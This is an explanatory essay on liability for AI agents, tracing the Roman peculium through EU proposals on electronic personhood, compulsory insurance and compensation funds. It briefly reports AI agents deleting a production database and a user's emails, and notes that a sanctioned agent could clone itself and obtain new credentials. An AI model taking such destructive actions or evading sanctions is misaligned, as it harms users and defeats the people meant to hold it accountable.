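# The Roman peculium, compulsory insurance and compensation funds in the EU debate on AI liability

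## How the Roman peculium limited liability, and the proposals to copy it for AI

An AI system cannot pay for a loss it causes. Current law treats it as property, so according to Mukherjee and Chang's *Operational Agency* (2026) it has no rights or duties and cannot be sued. A coding agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision) from the company Replit deleted a production database, the kind that a live service runs on. Another agent, OpenClaw, deleted a Meta director's emails by mistake. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) lists both cases and notes that users who want redress today depend on human processes. Some person or company with money has to pay, and lawmakers have to decide which one and up to what amount.

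In ancient Rome, a master could let a slave manage a fund of money or goods, the *peculium*, and trade with it. The slave owned nothing and could not be sued, so people who had done business with the slave sued the master, and could usually recover only up to the value of the fund. Since 2008, several authors have proposed a comparable fund for robots and AI agents, called a *digital peculium*. The European Union has considered other instruments: electronic personhood (a legal status under which an AI system would itself owe compensation), compulsory liability insurance, compensation funds that pay victims collectively, eased rules of proof, and liability for defective products.

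The *operator* of an AI system is the person who controls the risk of running it and benefits from its use. A *contract claim* is a claim by someone who made an agreement and did not get what it promised. A *tort claim* is a claim for harm by someone who need never have dealt with the defendant, such as a pedestrian knocked down by a delivery robot. Under *strict liability*, the defendant pays without proof of fault. A *liability cap* is a legal maximum on what a liable person must pay. A *capped asset pool* is a separate fund that pays claims until it runs out, after which claimants can recover nothing more. The peculium was roughly a capped asset pool, but with exceptions that anyone who wants to copy it has to take into account.

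### Who owned the fund, and how the cap worked

Heine and Quintavalla (2023), in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, trace the problem to the period after the second century BC, when Rome's conquests sharply increased the number of slaves and heads of households began to let them run whole businesses. Under the old civil law, an agreement bound only the people who made it, so a master could keep what a slave had bought and owe the seller nothing. Sellers grew reluctant to deal with other people's slaves. The praetors, the magistrates in charge of litigation, responded over time by creating six actions against the master, three of which capped his liability.

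According to Katz's *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* (2008), the peculium could hold any kind of property, including other slaves who had their own peculium. The master legally owned all of it, but in daily life people treated it as the slave's, and slaves commonly used it to buy their freedom.

In the best-known of the six actions, the *actio de peculio*, the creditor sued the master. The court valued the fund as it stood at judgment, which might be well after the deal, and deducted whatever the slave owed the master, so the master in effect collected first. The master then had to pay the creditor's claim up to the amount that remained. Katz notes that the creditor could sue even if the master had forbidden the transaction.

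### What lifted the cap

A master who ordered a particular deal, or ratified it afterwards, owed the whole debt (*actio quod iussu*). He had to give the order before witnesses, by letter, on oath or through a messenger. Whoever put a slave in charge of a business (*actio institoria*) or a ship (*actio exercitoria*) was likewise liable without limit for every deal within the terms of the appointment. A merchant in a distant port could therefore supply a ship's captain without knowing the size of any peculium.

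Masters could restrict a shop manager's authority by posting a notice, and the jurists set detailed rules for doing so. Pagallo (2013), in *Contracts*, a chapter of *The Laws of Robots*, quotes these rules from the *Digest*, the emperor Justinian's compilation of Roman legal writing. The notice had to hang in front of the shop, in plain letters legible from the ground, and in Greek or Latin depending on the place. If rain or age destroyed it, the master was liable.

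The master's liability was capped at the value of the peculium plus any benefit he had received. If the slave had spent borrowed money on the master's affairs, the lender could claim that amount on top of the peculium (*actio de in rem verso*). Even reasonable spending on the slave's food and clothing counted as a benefit to the master.

Since the master owned the fund, he could try to empty it before judgment. Katz raises this question and leaves it open, but the jurist Ulpian answers it in the *Digest*'s title on the peculium. The praetor counted whatever was missing through the master's bad faith as still part of the fund.

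Without the *actio tributoria*, a master could let a slave run several ventures at once, knowing that the master's own loans would be repaid before other creditors were paid. Under the action, a master who knew that the slave was trading with goods from the peculium lost this priority and had to share the trading stock with the other creditors in proportion to their claims.

Suppose the fund holds 10,000, the slave owes the master 3,000, and a lender claims 9,000. Under the plain *actio de peculio* the lender recovers 7,000 and loses the other 2,000. Changing one fact at a time gives these results:

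| Changed fact | Lender recovers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The slave spent 1,500 of the loan on the master's house | 8,500 | 7,000 from the fund, plus the 1,500 benefit |
| The master knew of the trade, and the whole fund is trading stock | 7,500 | Master and lender share 10,000 in the ratio 3,000 to 9,000 |
| The master took 2,000 out of the fund to defeat the lender | 7,000 | The 2,000 counts as still there |
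| The master ordered the loan | 9,000 | No cap |

These rules served people with contract claims, who had chosen to deal with the slave and could have read the notice, asked for a pledge or gone elsewhere. People whom the slave robbed or injured had no such choice, so the master faced *noxal liability* for those wrongs. If the slave had acted with intent or negligence, the master could either pay the damages or surrender the slave to the victim, as Cursi (2026) describes in an *IA* essay on Roman law and AI liability.

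This was also a kind of cap, since a master had little reason to pay 5,000 in damages for a slave worth 2,000. Katz calls it a blunt instrument, because the slave's value had nothing to do with the size of the harm, and says that the two sides generally settled for money. He also wonders whether a person harmed by a robot might one day have the right to take ownership of it. That right could be worth something for an expensive machine, but usually very little for software, because the owner can keep a copy.

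### The modern versions

Katz, a technology lawyer, considered what should happen if a program that buys and sells shares, commodities or mobile phone minutes went out of control and vastly overpaid. In his scheme registration is voluntary, but the owner of an unregistered agent is strictly liable for whatever it does. The owner of a registered agent gets limited liability in exchange for a ring-fenced fund backed by a bank or insurer. The owner would probably have to deposit the full amount at first. Once the bank or insurer understood the agent's risks better, an annual fee could replace part of the deposit.

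Only people who contract with the agent can claim on this fund. A register would show them who owns the agent, how large its fund is and what other claims may already fall on it. Each new deal would earmark enough of the fund to cover its agreed maximum exposure, so a careful trader could see that 8,000 of a 10,000 fund was already earmarked. If the fund runs out, the trader bears the remaining loss, though Katz expects the cap not to apply to fraud or to dangerous goods that cause death or injury.

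Pagallo, who had already compared robots with Roman slaves in a 2011 article, objects to the ordinary rule that a robot is its user's tool and the user is fully liable for any error, because it could ruin people or deter them from using robots. Under the digital peculium, the owner sets aside a portfolio against which the robot's counterparties can claim, and the owner's liability is limited to its value, possibly with compulsory insurance as well. In a stronger version, only the robot is liable, and its designers, makers, operators and users are not. If the portfolio were empty, the creditor could then claim only from an insurer, if there is one.

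This may be tolerable for a robot trader, whose mistakes mostly affect other traders and mostly cause *pure economic loss*, financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. Driverless cars are a harder case. Pagallo thinks a digital peculium could pay for some road accidents, but concedes that harm to strangers generally goes beyond the contractual mechanism and calls for other rules, such as strict liability or liability for negligent control. Roman law made roughly the same distinction between contractual dealings and harm to strangers.

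Izumo (2018), in *Digital Specific Property of Robots*, uses the example of an autonomous taxi to argue that a robot can have such a fund without being a legal person. The Roman rules that protected masters and creditors could apply again without disrupting the rest of the law. Under those rules, the owner would provide the fund and contract creditors would claim on it. Once it was empty, they would get nothing more unless the owner had ordered the deal, profited from it or wrongfully withdrawn assets from the fund.

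Later proposals widen the class of claimants. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) liken the digital peculium to an escrow account, in which a neutral party holds money until it falls due. Agents would need registered capital or insurance against damages, including damages that do not arise from a contract. The scheme assumes an owner who can put the money in. An empty account becomes a reason to stop the agent, and the proposed sanctions include loss of registration and bank accounts that deactivate when depleted. Stopping the agent can protect future victims but does not compensate people it has already harmed. Even that protection may fail because, as Leibo and colleagues point out, a sanctioned agent could clone itself and acquire new credentials. For agents whose owner has died or cannot be found, Leibo and colleagues draw on maritime law, under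 which a court can seize and sell the ship itself.

Xu's *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes a model called self-liability through stake, in which an AI agent posts its own cryptocurrency as collateral for the damage it may do. This damage includes market losses and injuries to bystanders hit by a delivery drone. An agent with a poor record must post more. Xu does not say who else would pay under this model if the stake ran out. Because new agents have no assets, Xu would let them pledge their reputation instead, which might discipline an agent but would not compensate anyone it harmed. Xu recommends starting with full liability for the human creator or operator, and moving to insurance and stakes as the market matures.

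The most worked-out scheme is also the narrowest. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, have the operator or a third party lock up a bond before the agent acts. A program on a blockchain holds the bond and pays the affected customer if, say, the agent deletes too many records and a restored backup does not make good the whole loss. A new action can go ahead only if

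B ≥ E + P

where B is the bond, E the exposure still open from earlier actions and P the most that the new action could cost the bond. This is the earmarking that Katz wanted, in working software. The bond should therefore never be too small for the payouts it has promised, but the customer bears any loss above the cap. Data leaks, irreversible transfers and physical harm are outside the scheme altogether, because nobody can credibly put a limit on them beforehand.

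In a simulated database test, the bond cut uncompensated harm by about half compared with a system that had only permissions and local recovery. An escrow account on a central platform cut it by the same amount. The reduction came from setting money aside in advance, and the blockchain changed only whom the parties had to trust.

### Objections to the analogy

Heine and Quintavalla qualify the comparison because slaves were people, who could think and feel, and did a far wider range of work than the AI systems of 2023. The gap in range has since narrowed, now that agents make payments and alter databases. The difference in motives matters more. A slave who traded well might buy freedom with the fund, but software has no such incentive, so a financial penalty has to influence the people who build and run it. Xu's stakes may be an exception if developers can make agents that avoid losing money,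 but that depends on how they train the agent, and the law governing the fund cannot guarantee it.

A Roman claimant might also have to prove that the slave was at fault, and it is unclear what fault would mean for a machine. Heine and Quintavalla suggest "mistakes" or "unpredictable behaviour" as substitutes. Their general reply is that the structural problem is the same, because in both cases someone profits from an agent they cannot fully predict or supervise, and outsiders need a reason to deal with that agent.

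Cursi, a professor of Roman law, argues that the slave's status is a poor model for robot liability. The Roman jurists knew that the slave was a person and merely applied the law of things to him. The master was liable because he held power over the household, not because the slave was legally a thing. A free son under his father's power was in the same legal position, including being subject to noxal surrender. Cursi sees nothing in that patriarchal arrangement that corresponds to owning a robot. She finds a better ancestor for modern liability in the rule on things thrown or poured from buildings. The occupier was liable to the passer-by whoever had done the throwing, and proof of care was no defence, because people had to be able to use the street safely.

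Cursi adds that a compensation pot for intelligent machines does not require electronic personality, and that creating such a personality might free the people behind the machine from liability and leave the victim able to claim only from the pot. Izumo's version avoids the first criticism because it does without personhood, but the second still applies, since any cap limits the victim to the pot, whoever the nominal debtor is.

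In *From Slaves to Synths*, Chesterman (2026) argues that laws that disappeared with slavery are "not the strongest case to be made" for a modern institution, and that legislators can create a limited-liability structure without them. This seems right, but it weakens the appeal to Rome more than the proposal itself. His practical worry is that developers will build autonomy into a system and then disclaim control over it, leaving victims to sue a machine that owns nothing. A fund set up before the agent acts would give victims something to claim against, but an operator with only 10,000 at stake has less reason to prevent a loss of 100,000. Chesterman would rather have traceable code, strict duties of oversight and compulsory financial security, with any limit on liability stated openly and subject to the rules that bind companies.

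Pagallo has also urged caution, remarking in a conference abstract that Roman law was much more complex than robotics experts usually present it. This matters because the peculium was only one part of a set of liability rules, some capped and some unlimited. Most historians think unlimited liability came first and the praetors added the capped actions later, but Luuk de Ligt has argued for the reverse. Heine and Quintavalla conclude that starting AI with limited liability is less fanciful than it sounds, though they admit that the evidence for either order is thin.

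By contrast, they say the appointment rule, applied to AI, would make the owner liable for the tasks that the system is supposed to perform in the owner's business. Most commercial agents have such tasks, such as answering customers, placing orders or maintaining a database. A Roman who gave a slave a post of this kind had no cap on his liability for the deals that came with it.

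## Parliament's 2017 proposals and the Expert Group's case against electronic personhood

On 16 February 2017, the European Parliament adopted *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution asking the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose a directive on civil liability for robots. The resolution did not itself change the law, and according to EU Reporter (2017), the Commission could decline to follow it as long as it gave reasons. The resolution became known for the idea of electronic personhood for the most sophisticated robots. A few lines earlier, Parliament had raised the idea of a fund that would limit the liability of the people who pay into it, which is much closer to a peculium.

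### What Parliament asked for

Parliament said that existing law let victims recover damages if they could trace a robot's act to a manufacturer, operator, owner or user who could have foreseen and avoided the harm. In some cases these people were strictly liable. MEPs expected the rules to fail once robots made their own decisions, because victims would no longer know who had to pay. They expected similar problems with contracts once machines chose counterparties and negotiated terms. They wrote in paragraph 56 that, for the time being, responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot".

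In paragraph 59 they asked the Commission to study "all possible legal solutions" and listed six:

- (a) compulsory insurance for certain categories of robot, which producers or owners would have to buy, as car owners do;
- (b) a compensation fund that would do more than pay for damage no insurance covers;
- (c) limited liability for a manufacturer, programmer, owner or user who contributes to a compensation fund, and also for those who jointly take out insurance;
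- (d) a choice between one general fund for all smart autonomous robots and a fund for each category, and between a single fee when a robot goes on the market and regular contributions during its lifetime;
- (e) an EU register in which anyone dealing with a robot could look up its number and find out what kind of fund stands behind it, who contributes, and the limits of the fund's liability for damage to property;
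- (f) in the long run, a legal status of electronic person for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots.

Points (c) to (e) describe a capped asset pool and do not require the robot to be a person. People pay in, the fund compensates, and the register publishes the limit, much as in Katz's scheme of 2008. A Roman peculium, however, belonged to one slave's business, which a creditor could assess, whereas Parliament's fund would cover a whole category of robots, or all of them. One accident is less likely to empty a large shared fund, but other people's contributions then cover a careless operator's accidents, unless operators with worse records pay higher fees. Parliament also named no exceptions to the limit, whereas a Roman master who ordered a deal was liable for it in full.

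Parliament's definition of a smart robot requires "at least a minor physical support", which leaves out the trading programs and coding agents for which a peculium seems best suited. The annex, which sets out what the directive should contain, includes compulsory insurance, a fund for uninsured damage and a register. It omits limited liability and electronic personhood, which Parliament only wanted studied.

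### Which losses a law could cap

In paragraph 52, Parliament wrote that, except for damage to property, a future law should not limit the type or amount of damages "on the sole grounds that damage is caused by a non-human agent". The annex repeats this almost word for word. A pedestrian should therefore recover as much for a leg broken by a robot as for one broken by a cyclist. Point (c) does not confine limited liability to property damage, but the register in point (e) would publish limits for property damage only, so MEPs probably meant limited liability to apply only there. Because of the phrase "sole grounds", a lawmaker could still cap damages for injury for another reason, for example because the same cap already applies to a comparable human activity.

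Roman law distinguished contract creditors from strangers, whereas Parliament distinguished kinds of loss, and the results can be odd. If a delivery robot scrapes a parked car, a law could cap the owner's claim, even though the owner has never dealt with the robot or had any reason to consult the register. If a robot adviser loses a client's savings, the client has suffered pure economic loss, not property damage, so on a literal reading paragraph 52 protects the whole claim, even though the client could have checked the limit before signing up.

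Putting injured people ahead of damaged cars is reasonable, but it does not depend on who could have protected themselves, whereas the Roman rules roughly did.

### The open letter of 2018

Critics concentrated on point (f). Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote an open letter to the Commission that had 257 signatories by 8 June 2018, according to *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), a RENFORCE Blog post by a signatory. Euronews (2018) reported that the letter called electronic personhood "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic".

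UP' Magazine printed the whole letter in *Is there any legal liability for robots?* The signatories denied that it would be impossible to prove who was liable for damage caused by a robot. They thought Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, partly because of science fiction. Their assessment of robots is much less convincing now that AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision. Their legal argument remains more persuasive, because a legislature can make an operator pay for acts the operator did not foresee, however capable the machine becomes.

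They then rejected three models for a robot's legal status:

- If the model were a human being, the robot would acquire rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, in conflict with human rights law. This does not follow, since the law can create a person with a handful of duties and no such rights.
- If the model were a company, there would have to be humans behind the robot to represent and direct it, and the signatories said there are none. That is hard to square with their confidence that victims can find someone to hold liable.
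- The third model was the trust, in which one person manages property for another's benefit. The signatories found it too complicated and objected that a human trustee would still be responsible in the last resort. For a victim this would be an advantage.

Pagallo (2018), in *Apples, oranges, robots*, points out that the list omits registers, insurance and modern forms of the peculium, all of which scholars had already proposed. The letter therefore contains no argument against points (c) to (e).

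The signatory on the RENFORCE Blog also reports a doubt about whether the EU could act at all. At a seminar in Utrecht, Sybe de Vries suggested that the EU might rely on its power to harmonise laws for the internal market, but that an entirely new civil law regime for robots would be difficult to achieve. An EU-wide fund would also be difficult, but less so, because the EU already has a directive on motor insurance. Pagallo notes that the Commission's April 2018 paper on AI did not mention electronic personhood.

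### The Expert Group's argument

The Commission had an independent group of lawyers, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, examine whether liability law needed to change. Pagallo was one of its 16 members. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), the group's report, also opposed electronic personhood, with a better argument than the open letter. Its key finding 8 is that autonomous systems do not need legal personality for the purposes of liability.

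The Expert Group first argued that the harm done by even fully autonomous technology generally comes from a risk that the law can assign to an existing person or company. Where current rules fail to assign that risk, the group preferred making new rules for existing people and companies over creating a new kind of legal person.

The Expert Group then considered how an electronic person would pay damages. Although the law could in theory create a person that had only obligations, a judgment for damages is worth something only if the debtor has assets, so someone would have to give the electronic person a fund. In the group's view, this "would amount to putting a cap on liability". Victims who were not fully compensated would try to sue the people or companies behind the machine, just as creditors of an insolvent company sometimes try to reach its owners, which the group called "piercing the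 electronic veil". If an electronic person were to earn and hold its own assets, the law would also need rules on what it could own and how it could enter into transactions.

Illustration 5 in the report applies this to a fully autonomous car that is liable in place of its operator. Accident victims receive compensation only if somebody pays for the car's insurance or gives the car assets, and the group asks who would do either. If the assets fall short, victims have a strong incentive to pursue the person who benefits from the car. If the assets cover what victims would get under existing liability and insurance rules, making the car a person is "a mere formality".

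The victim gets the smaller of the loss from the accident and the car's assets. If the loss is 100,000 and the car has 30,000, the victim bears 70,000 that the operator would otherwise have owed. If the car has 100,000, the victim is fully compensated, but the operator could have put the same money into insurance or a deposit without making the car a legal person.

"Mere formality" slightly overstates the point, because money set aside in advance is still there if the operator goes bankrupt, and a victim with a single named debtor doesn't have to work out which of several companies was responsible. But a lawmaker can secure both benefits without personhood, so the group's conclusion stands. The group's argument seems to me decisive, as far as accident victims are concerned, against a scheme in which the machine is the only debtor.

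### Pools that the argument does not reach

Companies have limited liability too, and legislators have kept it even though creditors try to get round it, so such attempts are not enough on their own to justify rejecting a cap. A cap should be judged by who bears the shortfall. A bank that lends to a small company can ask for the director's personal guarantee or charge more interest, but a pedestrian hit by a car has no chance to negotiate terms beforehand. The table shows three ways to arrange a pool of 30,000 when the loss is 100,000 and the operator is solvent.

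| Arrangement | An injured stranger receives | A creditor who knew the limit receives |
|---|---|---|
| The machine is the only debtor | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| The pool pays first and the operator owes the rest | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| The limit binds only creditors who knew of it | 100,000 | 30,000 |

In the second arrangement the operator is openly liable, so nobody needs to pierce a veil. The pool serves as security, and the victim still has 30,000 if the operator goes bankrupt. The Expert Group's argument does not apply to this arrangement, but the operator loses the protection from ruin that the peculium's supporters wanted.

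The third arrangement keeps the cap. A wholesaler might look up a purchasing agent, see a fund of 30,000 and still ship goods worth 100,000 on credit. It could have charged for that risk or refused it, so it has little ground for complaint when the fund runs out. Illustration 5 concerns accident victims and has little bearing on this case. The Expert Group observed that strict liability typically covers physical harm but not pure economic loss, so a creditor like this one would usually depend on the contract anyway.

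The wholesaler and the operator could write a limit into their contract. A statutory fund would add money that the operator's other creditors cannot take, and a public record of the fund's size. The main difficulty is deciding who "knew" of the limit. A wholesaler's software can query a register before every order, but few consumers would check it, and an entry they never read is weak evidence that they accepted the risk. The Romans had a similar problem with notices outside shops.

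Key finding 8 therefore concerns only personhood and does not rule out the capped pool. The Expert Group mentioned Parliament's points (c) and (d) in a footnote without assessing them, and elsewhere accepted that a cap may help make some risks insurable.

### The functional case for personhood

Bertolini and Episcopo (2021), in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, agree that AI systems are objects and that personhood is probably unnecessary for many of them, but they object to ruling it out for all. They argue that the law made companies legal persons because this was useful, and that it could do the same for a specific class of machines. Each machine would need registration, public disclosure, minimum capital and possibly insurance. The people who helped to create and run it could hold shares, receive its profits and bear the cost of liability in proportion.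 Its earnings would add to the money available for claims.

This answers the "who?" in Illustration 5, since investors supply the capital and the machine's revenue tops it up. A registered machine would also give every claimant one obvious defendant, which would address a problem that the Expert Group's own proposals may have made worse. Bertolini and Episcopo note that after a crash, a victim might have claims against the car's producer, the company that runs its supporting services, the owner and the driver. Dividing liability among them is expensive enough to deter small claims.

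If shareholders can lose only what they put in, a victim whose loss exceeds the capital still faces the same shortfall. If they must pay the excess as well, their liability has no cap, and the machine's legal personhood mainly gives victims a convenient party to sue. An ordinary company that owns a single taxi could already do that. Bertolini and Episcopo themselves ultimately prefer strict liability for one clearly identified party, the one who benefits from the technology and controls its risks.

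### Pagallo's fund without a person

Pagallo thinks both sides confuse two questions. One is whether an AI system should be a legal person, with rights and duties of its own. The other is whether it can be what he calls an accountable agent, which creates rights and obligations in business without being a person. Roman slaves did this, and he argues that the European Union did too, for almost two decades before it had legal personality. He would drop full personhood for the medium term but take seriously new forms of peculium, which he considers the reasonable part of Parliament's resolution. His position is compatible with key finding 8, which rejects only personhood.

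Dropping personhood removes the worry about robot rights but, as with Izumo's version, does not help a victim once the fund is empty. Pagallo's main example is public car sharing, where a digital peculium built into the system could compensate road accident victims as public funds do today. Those funds supplement compulsory insurance and do not release the driver from liability. A car's peculium would likewise leave victims no worse off than they are now, but only if the operator stayed liable for any damages it did not cover.

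He calls the choice an empirical matter and recommends trials like those in Japan's special zones for robot testing, which began in Fukuoka in 2003. Trials could provide the figures needed to set the size of a fund, namely how often robots cause damage and how much, but they cannot determine whether an injured stranger should bear losses that exceed the fund.

### Agents with assets of their own

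More recent work casts doubt on the Expert Group's first premise, that harm can generally be assigned to an existing person. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a founder who uses a team of AI agents instead of staff and lets them work without human oversight. If the agents do something that would be a civil wrong for a human, it may be difficult to hold the founder vicariously liable, as an employer is for the wrongs of employees.

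Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe two ways to close this gap. One is to register every contract-making AI agent to an identified human or organisation that is accountable for everything the agent does. They see a legal obstacle, because few legal systems hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor control, and even strict product liability has exceptions of this kind. Agency law also binds a principal only to acts within the agent's actual or apparent authority, which is hard to define when the instruction is "go make $1 million".

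The other way is to let agents sue and be sued in their own name, as the law came to do for corporations. Hadfield and Koh add that such agents would need to own and control assets that a court could seize to satisfy a judgment. They present this as a possibility and do not choose between the two.

Their objection to the first route describes existing law well, but it is a weaker reason not to change that law. The Expert Group had already proposed reconsidering defences that assume human control, and holding operators liable for autonomous systems as they would be for human helpers doing the same job. The founder in the example decided to run the agents and would have kept the profits, so a rule based on control and benefit would clearly apply to the founder. Registration could help victims find the person liable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a system in which a registrar holds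 the identity of the legal person behind each agent, and software checks the agent's actions against its legal terms before they go ahead.

The second route requires assets, which answers the objection that a person without them is useless to victims. It leaves the cap in place and adds a danger, because an agent that controls its own money can also spend it. Pagallo quotes a warning from a 2017 article by Bryson, Diamantis and Grant that "money can flow out of accounts just as easily as it can flow in". The Roman rule against emptying the fund in bad faith worked because the master was there to pay. The same rule would give the victim nothing if the agent were the only debtor and had already spent the money.

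## How compulsory insurance and compensation funds work, compared with a capped pool

Drivers can also run out of money before their victims claim. EU law therefore lets victims claim from the driver's insurer or, if the driver was uninsured, from a guarantee fund. The driver's own liability is not capped at the money set aside. This is the main difference from a peculium, and it makes motor insurance the obvious model for insuring robots.

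### How motor insurance pays a victim

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/103/EC* (2009), usually called the Motor Insurance Directive, requires member states to ensure that vehicles based there are insured against liability for their use. Policyholders pay the premiums. The policy must cover at least €1.3 million per accident for property damage and, for injuries, either €6.45 million per accident or €1.3 million per victim.

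Under compulsory insurance, the insurer has to pay once somebody covered by the policy is liable. According to the official EUR-Lex summary *Civil liability insurance for motor vehicles*, national law still decides who is liable and for how much. Compulsory insurance therefore helps to get a debt paid but does not create it. If a law capped a robot owner's liability at €250,000, the owner's insurer would owe no more than that.

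The victim can claim directly from the insurer and does not have to bear an excess, the first part of a loss that policyholders often pay themselves. The insurer cannot refuse to pay because the driver had no licence or no permission to drive, or because the car did not meet technical safety rules. In *Criminal proceedings against Ruiz Bernaldez* (1996), the Court of Justice held that the insurer must also pay the victims of drunk drivers, though its contract may allow it to recover the money from the insured.

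This right of *recourse* lets the law punish the policyholder without punishing the victim. *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou* (Emiliou, 2026) quotes an Italian statute of 1969 under which the insurer could not rely on the policy's terms to refuse to pay the victim, but could later recover from the insured whatever those terms would have let it refuse. On this model, an operator who had switched off a robot's safety monitoring might have to repay the insurer, but the injured pedestrian's compensation would not be reduced.

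Recourse becomes awkward when the victim is also the policyholder. Marson and Ferris (2024), in *The Motor Vehicles Insurance Directive and the Nullifying of an Insurance Policy?*, describe a French case in which a man told his insurer that he was his car's only driver, then was injured as a passenger while a drunk driver was at the wheel. The insurer wanted the contract annulled because of the false statement. Annulment would have left the French guarantee fund to pay. The Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the insurer had to compensate him and could not reclaim the money from him, unless he had abused his rights. Marson and Ferris worry that insurers will use this exception to escape claims.

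Article 10 requires every member state to have a body that compensates the victims of uninsured and unidentified vehicles, at least up to the compulsory minimum. Victims apply to it directly and need not prove that the driver cannot or will not pay. Member states may exclude passengers who got in knowing that the car was uninsured, and may limit claims for property damage by unidentified vehicles. Article 10 does not prescribe how to finance the body, and states may let it recover money from the driver. Since a 2021 amendment, a similar body must compensate victims when the insurer goes bankrupt, and states may make insurers contribute to it.

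A driverless car comes under these rules because the directive defines vehicles by speed and weight, regardless of who or what is driving. It covers land vehicles designed to exceed 25 km/h, or 14 km/h if they weigh more than 25 kg. It does not cover delivery robots that move at walking pace or agents that exist only as software.

### What the Expert Group recommended

In key finding 33, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies concluded that compulsory insurance becomes more suitable as harm becomes more frequent or severe, and as operators become less able to compensate victims themselves. The group considered transport, hazardous activities and certain professions among the best candidates. But it did not want lawmakers to require insurance under every strict liability rule. Some operators can pay the expected losses out of their own funds, and insurers may have too little experience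 with a new technology to calculate a price. If the law requires proof of insurance that no insurer offers, it effectively bans the technology.

The group suggested two partial remedies. The law could cap liability for certain risks at a regularly adjusted amount, as strict liability statutes often do. Or it could require operators to have cover but let them provide financial security other than insurance. A ring-fenced deposit would presumably qualify.

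So the group that rejected electronic personhood was willing to accept both a cap and set-aside assets, with an existing person or company as the debtor. In a peculium, the size of the fund determines the cap, but the group did not suggest that an operator's deposit should do the same.

Key finding 34 deals with victims who are entitled to compensation but cannot collect it. The group saw no need for new general funds if the liability rules work properly. But it wanted a fund for harm caused by uninsured or unidentified technology wherever insurance is compulsory, with Article 10 as a possible model. This fund would be much narrower than the one in Parliament's 2017 resolution, because paying into it would not limit anyone's liability.

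The group added two suggestions for cases that ordinary insurance covers poorly. People seriously injured through hacking often cannot identify the hacker, so the state could compensate them as it does victims of violent crime. Catastrophic losses may not be fully insurable, and may need a partnership between the state and private insurers like the one covering American nuclear power plants.

### Parliament's draft regulation of October 2020

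The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) is a resolution with a complete draft regulation attached. According to the Parliament's summary, MEPs adopted it by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. They now thought legal personality for AI was unnecessary, and their draft combined strict liability with compulsory insurance and caps. The draft was a request to the Commission and never became law.

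Operators of listed high-risk systems would have been liable even if they had taken every care and the machine had acted autonomously. Their only general excuse would have been force majeure, meaning an extraordinary event outside their control. Article 5 capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury, and at €1 million for property damage or for significant immaterial harm that led to a verifiable economic loss. If a single operation of the system harmed several people and their claims together exceeded the cap, each would receive proportionately less.

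If a machine injured ten people and each had losses of €1 million, under the draft they would share €2 million and receive €200,000 each. A motor insurer with the minimum cover of €6.45 million per accident could pay them €645,000 each, and the driver might still owe the rest. MEPs justified the low ceiling in a recital by saying that it concerned harm to a single person from a single operation. That reason does not fit a ceiling that several victims have to share.

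Operators had to insure themselves up to these amounts, but an existing "voluntary corporate insurance fund" would meet this requirement if it was large enough. This comes close to a capped pool. For an accident that injures people, a company could hold €2 million in a fund and owe no more than €2 million under the regulation. But the law would set the figure, so an operator could not reduce its liability by putting less into the fund. It also could not use a contract to limit victims' rights under the regulation.

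The draft capped claims by strangers but did not limit additional claims in contract, almost the reverse of the *actio de peculio*. The cap applied even to negligent operators. For systems not on the high-risk list, operators were liable only if at fault, which the law would presume, but national law set the amount, possibly without a cap. A careless operator could therefore owe less for an accident with a high-risk system than for the same accident with a safer one.

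Parliament opposed using a publicly funded EU compensation scheme to fill gaps in insurance. It accepted temporary national funds in exceptional cases, such as an accident with losses far above the caps, or harm by a system that was not yet on the high-risk list and so had no compulsory insurance. The draft did not specify who would finance these funds. MEPs also did not want to leave compulsory insurance entirely to the market, because they expected high premiums, standard policies that suited nobody, and operators who bought the cheapest cover instead of the best.

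### Who pays for a €1 million accident

In an invented example, an AI agent steers a delivery robot into a cyclist, who suffers losses of €1 million. The operator has put €250,000 into a pool for the robot. Unless a cap applies, the operator is strictly liable for the whole loss. An insurer or guarantee fund, if there is one, covers up to €1.3 million per victim, as in motor insurance.

| Arrangement | Who pays the cyclist | What the cyclist loses |
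|---|---|---|
| Pool alone | Pool €250,000 | €750,000 |
| Full liability with insurance | Insurer €1 million | Nothing |
| Insolvent operator with no pool or insurance, but a guarantee fund | Fund €1 million | Nothing |
| Pool, with the operator liable for the rest | Pool €250,000, operator €750,000 | Nothing, if the operator can pay |

With insurance, operators as a group pay for the accident through their premiums. If the operator is uninsured, the guarantee fund can try to recover its €1 million from them, but it will get little if they are insolvent, so whoever finances the fund bears the loss. If insurers finance it through a levy, careful operators will probably pay for one who broke the law by not insuring.

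How much the cyclist recovers under the last arrangement depends on the operator's other assets. If the operator has only €100,000 outside the pool, the cyclist still loses €650,000. A lawmaker could close this gap by requiring insurance for everything above €250,000. The pool would then pay small claims quickly and the insurer would deal only with large ones, which should make the policy cheaper. This seems a better use of a pool than capping liability at the amount it holds.

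### Who has a reason to prevent the accident

Suppose the chance of this accident is 10% a year, and the operator could cut it to 5% by spending €30,000 a year on better sensors and supervision. The expected loss would fall from €100,000 to €50,000 a year, so the spending is worthwhile.

The precaution is not worthwhile for an operator whose liability is capped at the pool. It reduces that operator's expected cost only from €25,000 to €12,500, so the sensible business decision is to skip it and let the cyclist carry most of the risk.

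More generally, let c be the cost of a precaution, d the reduction in the chance of an accident, L the loss and K the size of a pool smaller than L. The precaution is worth its cost to society if

c < d × L

but the operator gains from it only if

c < d × K

With the figures above, the pool would have to exceed €600,000 before the operator had a financial reason to act.

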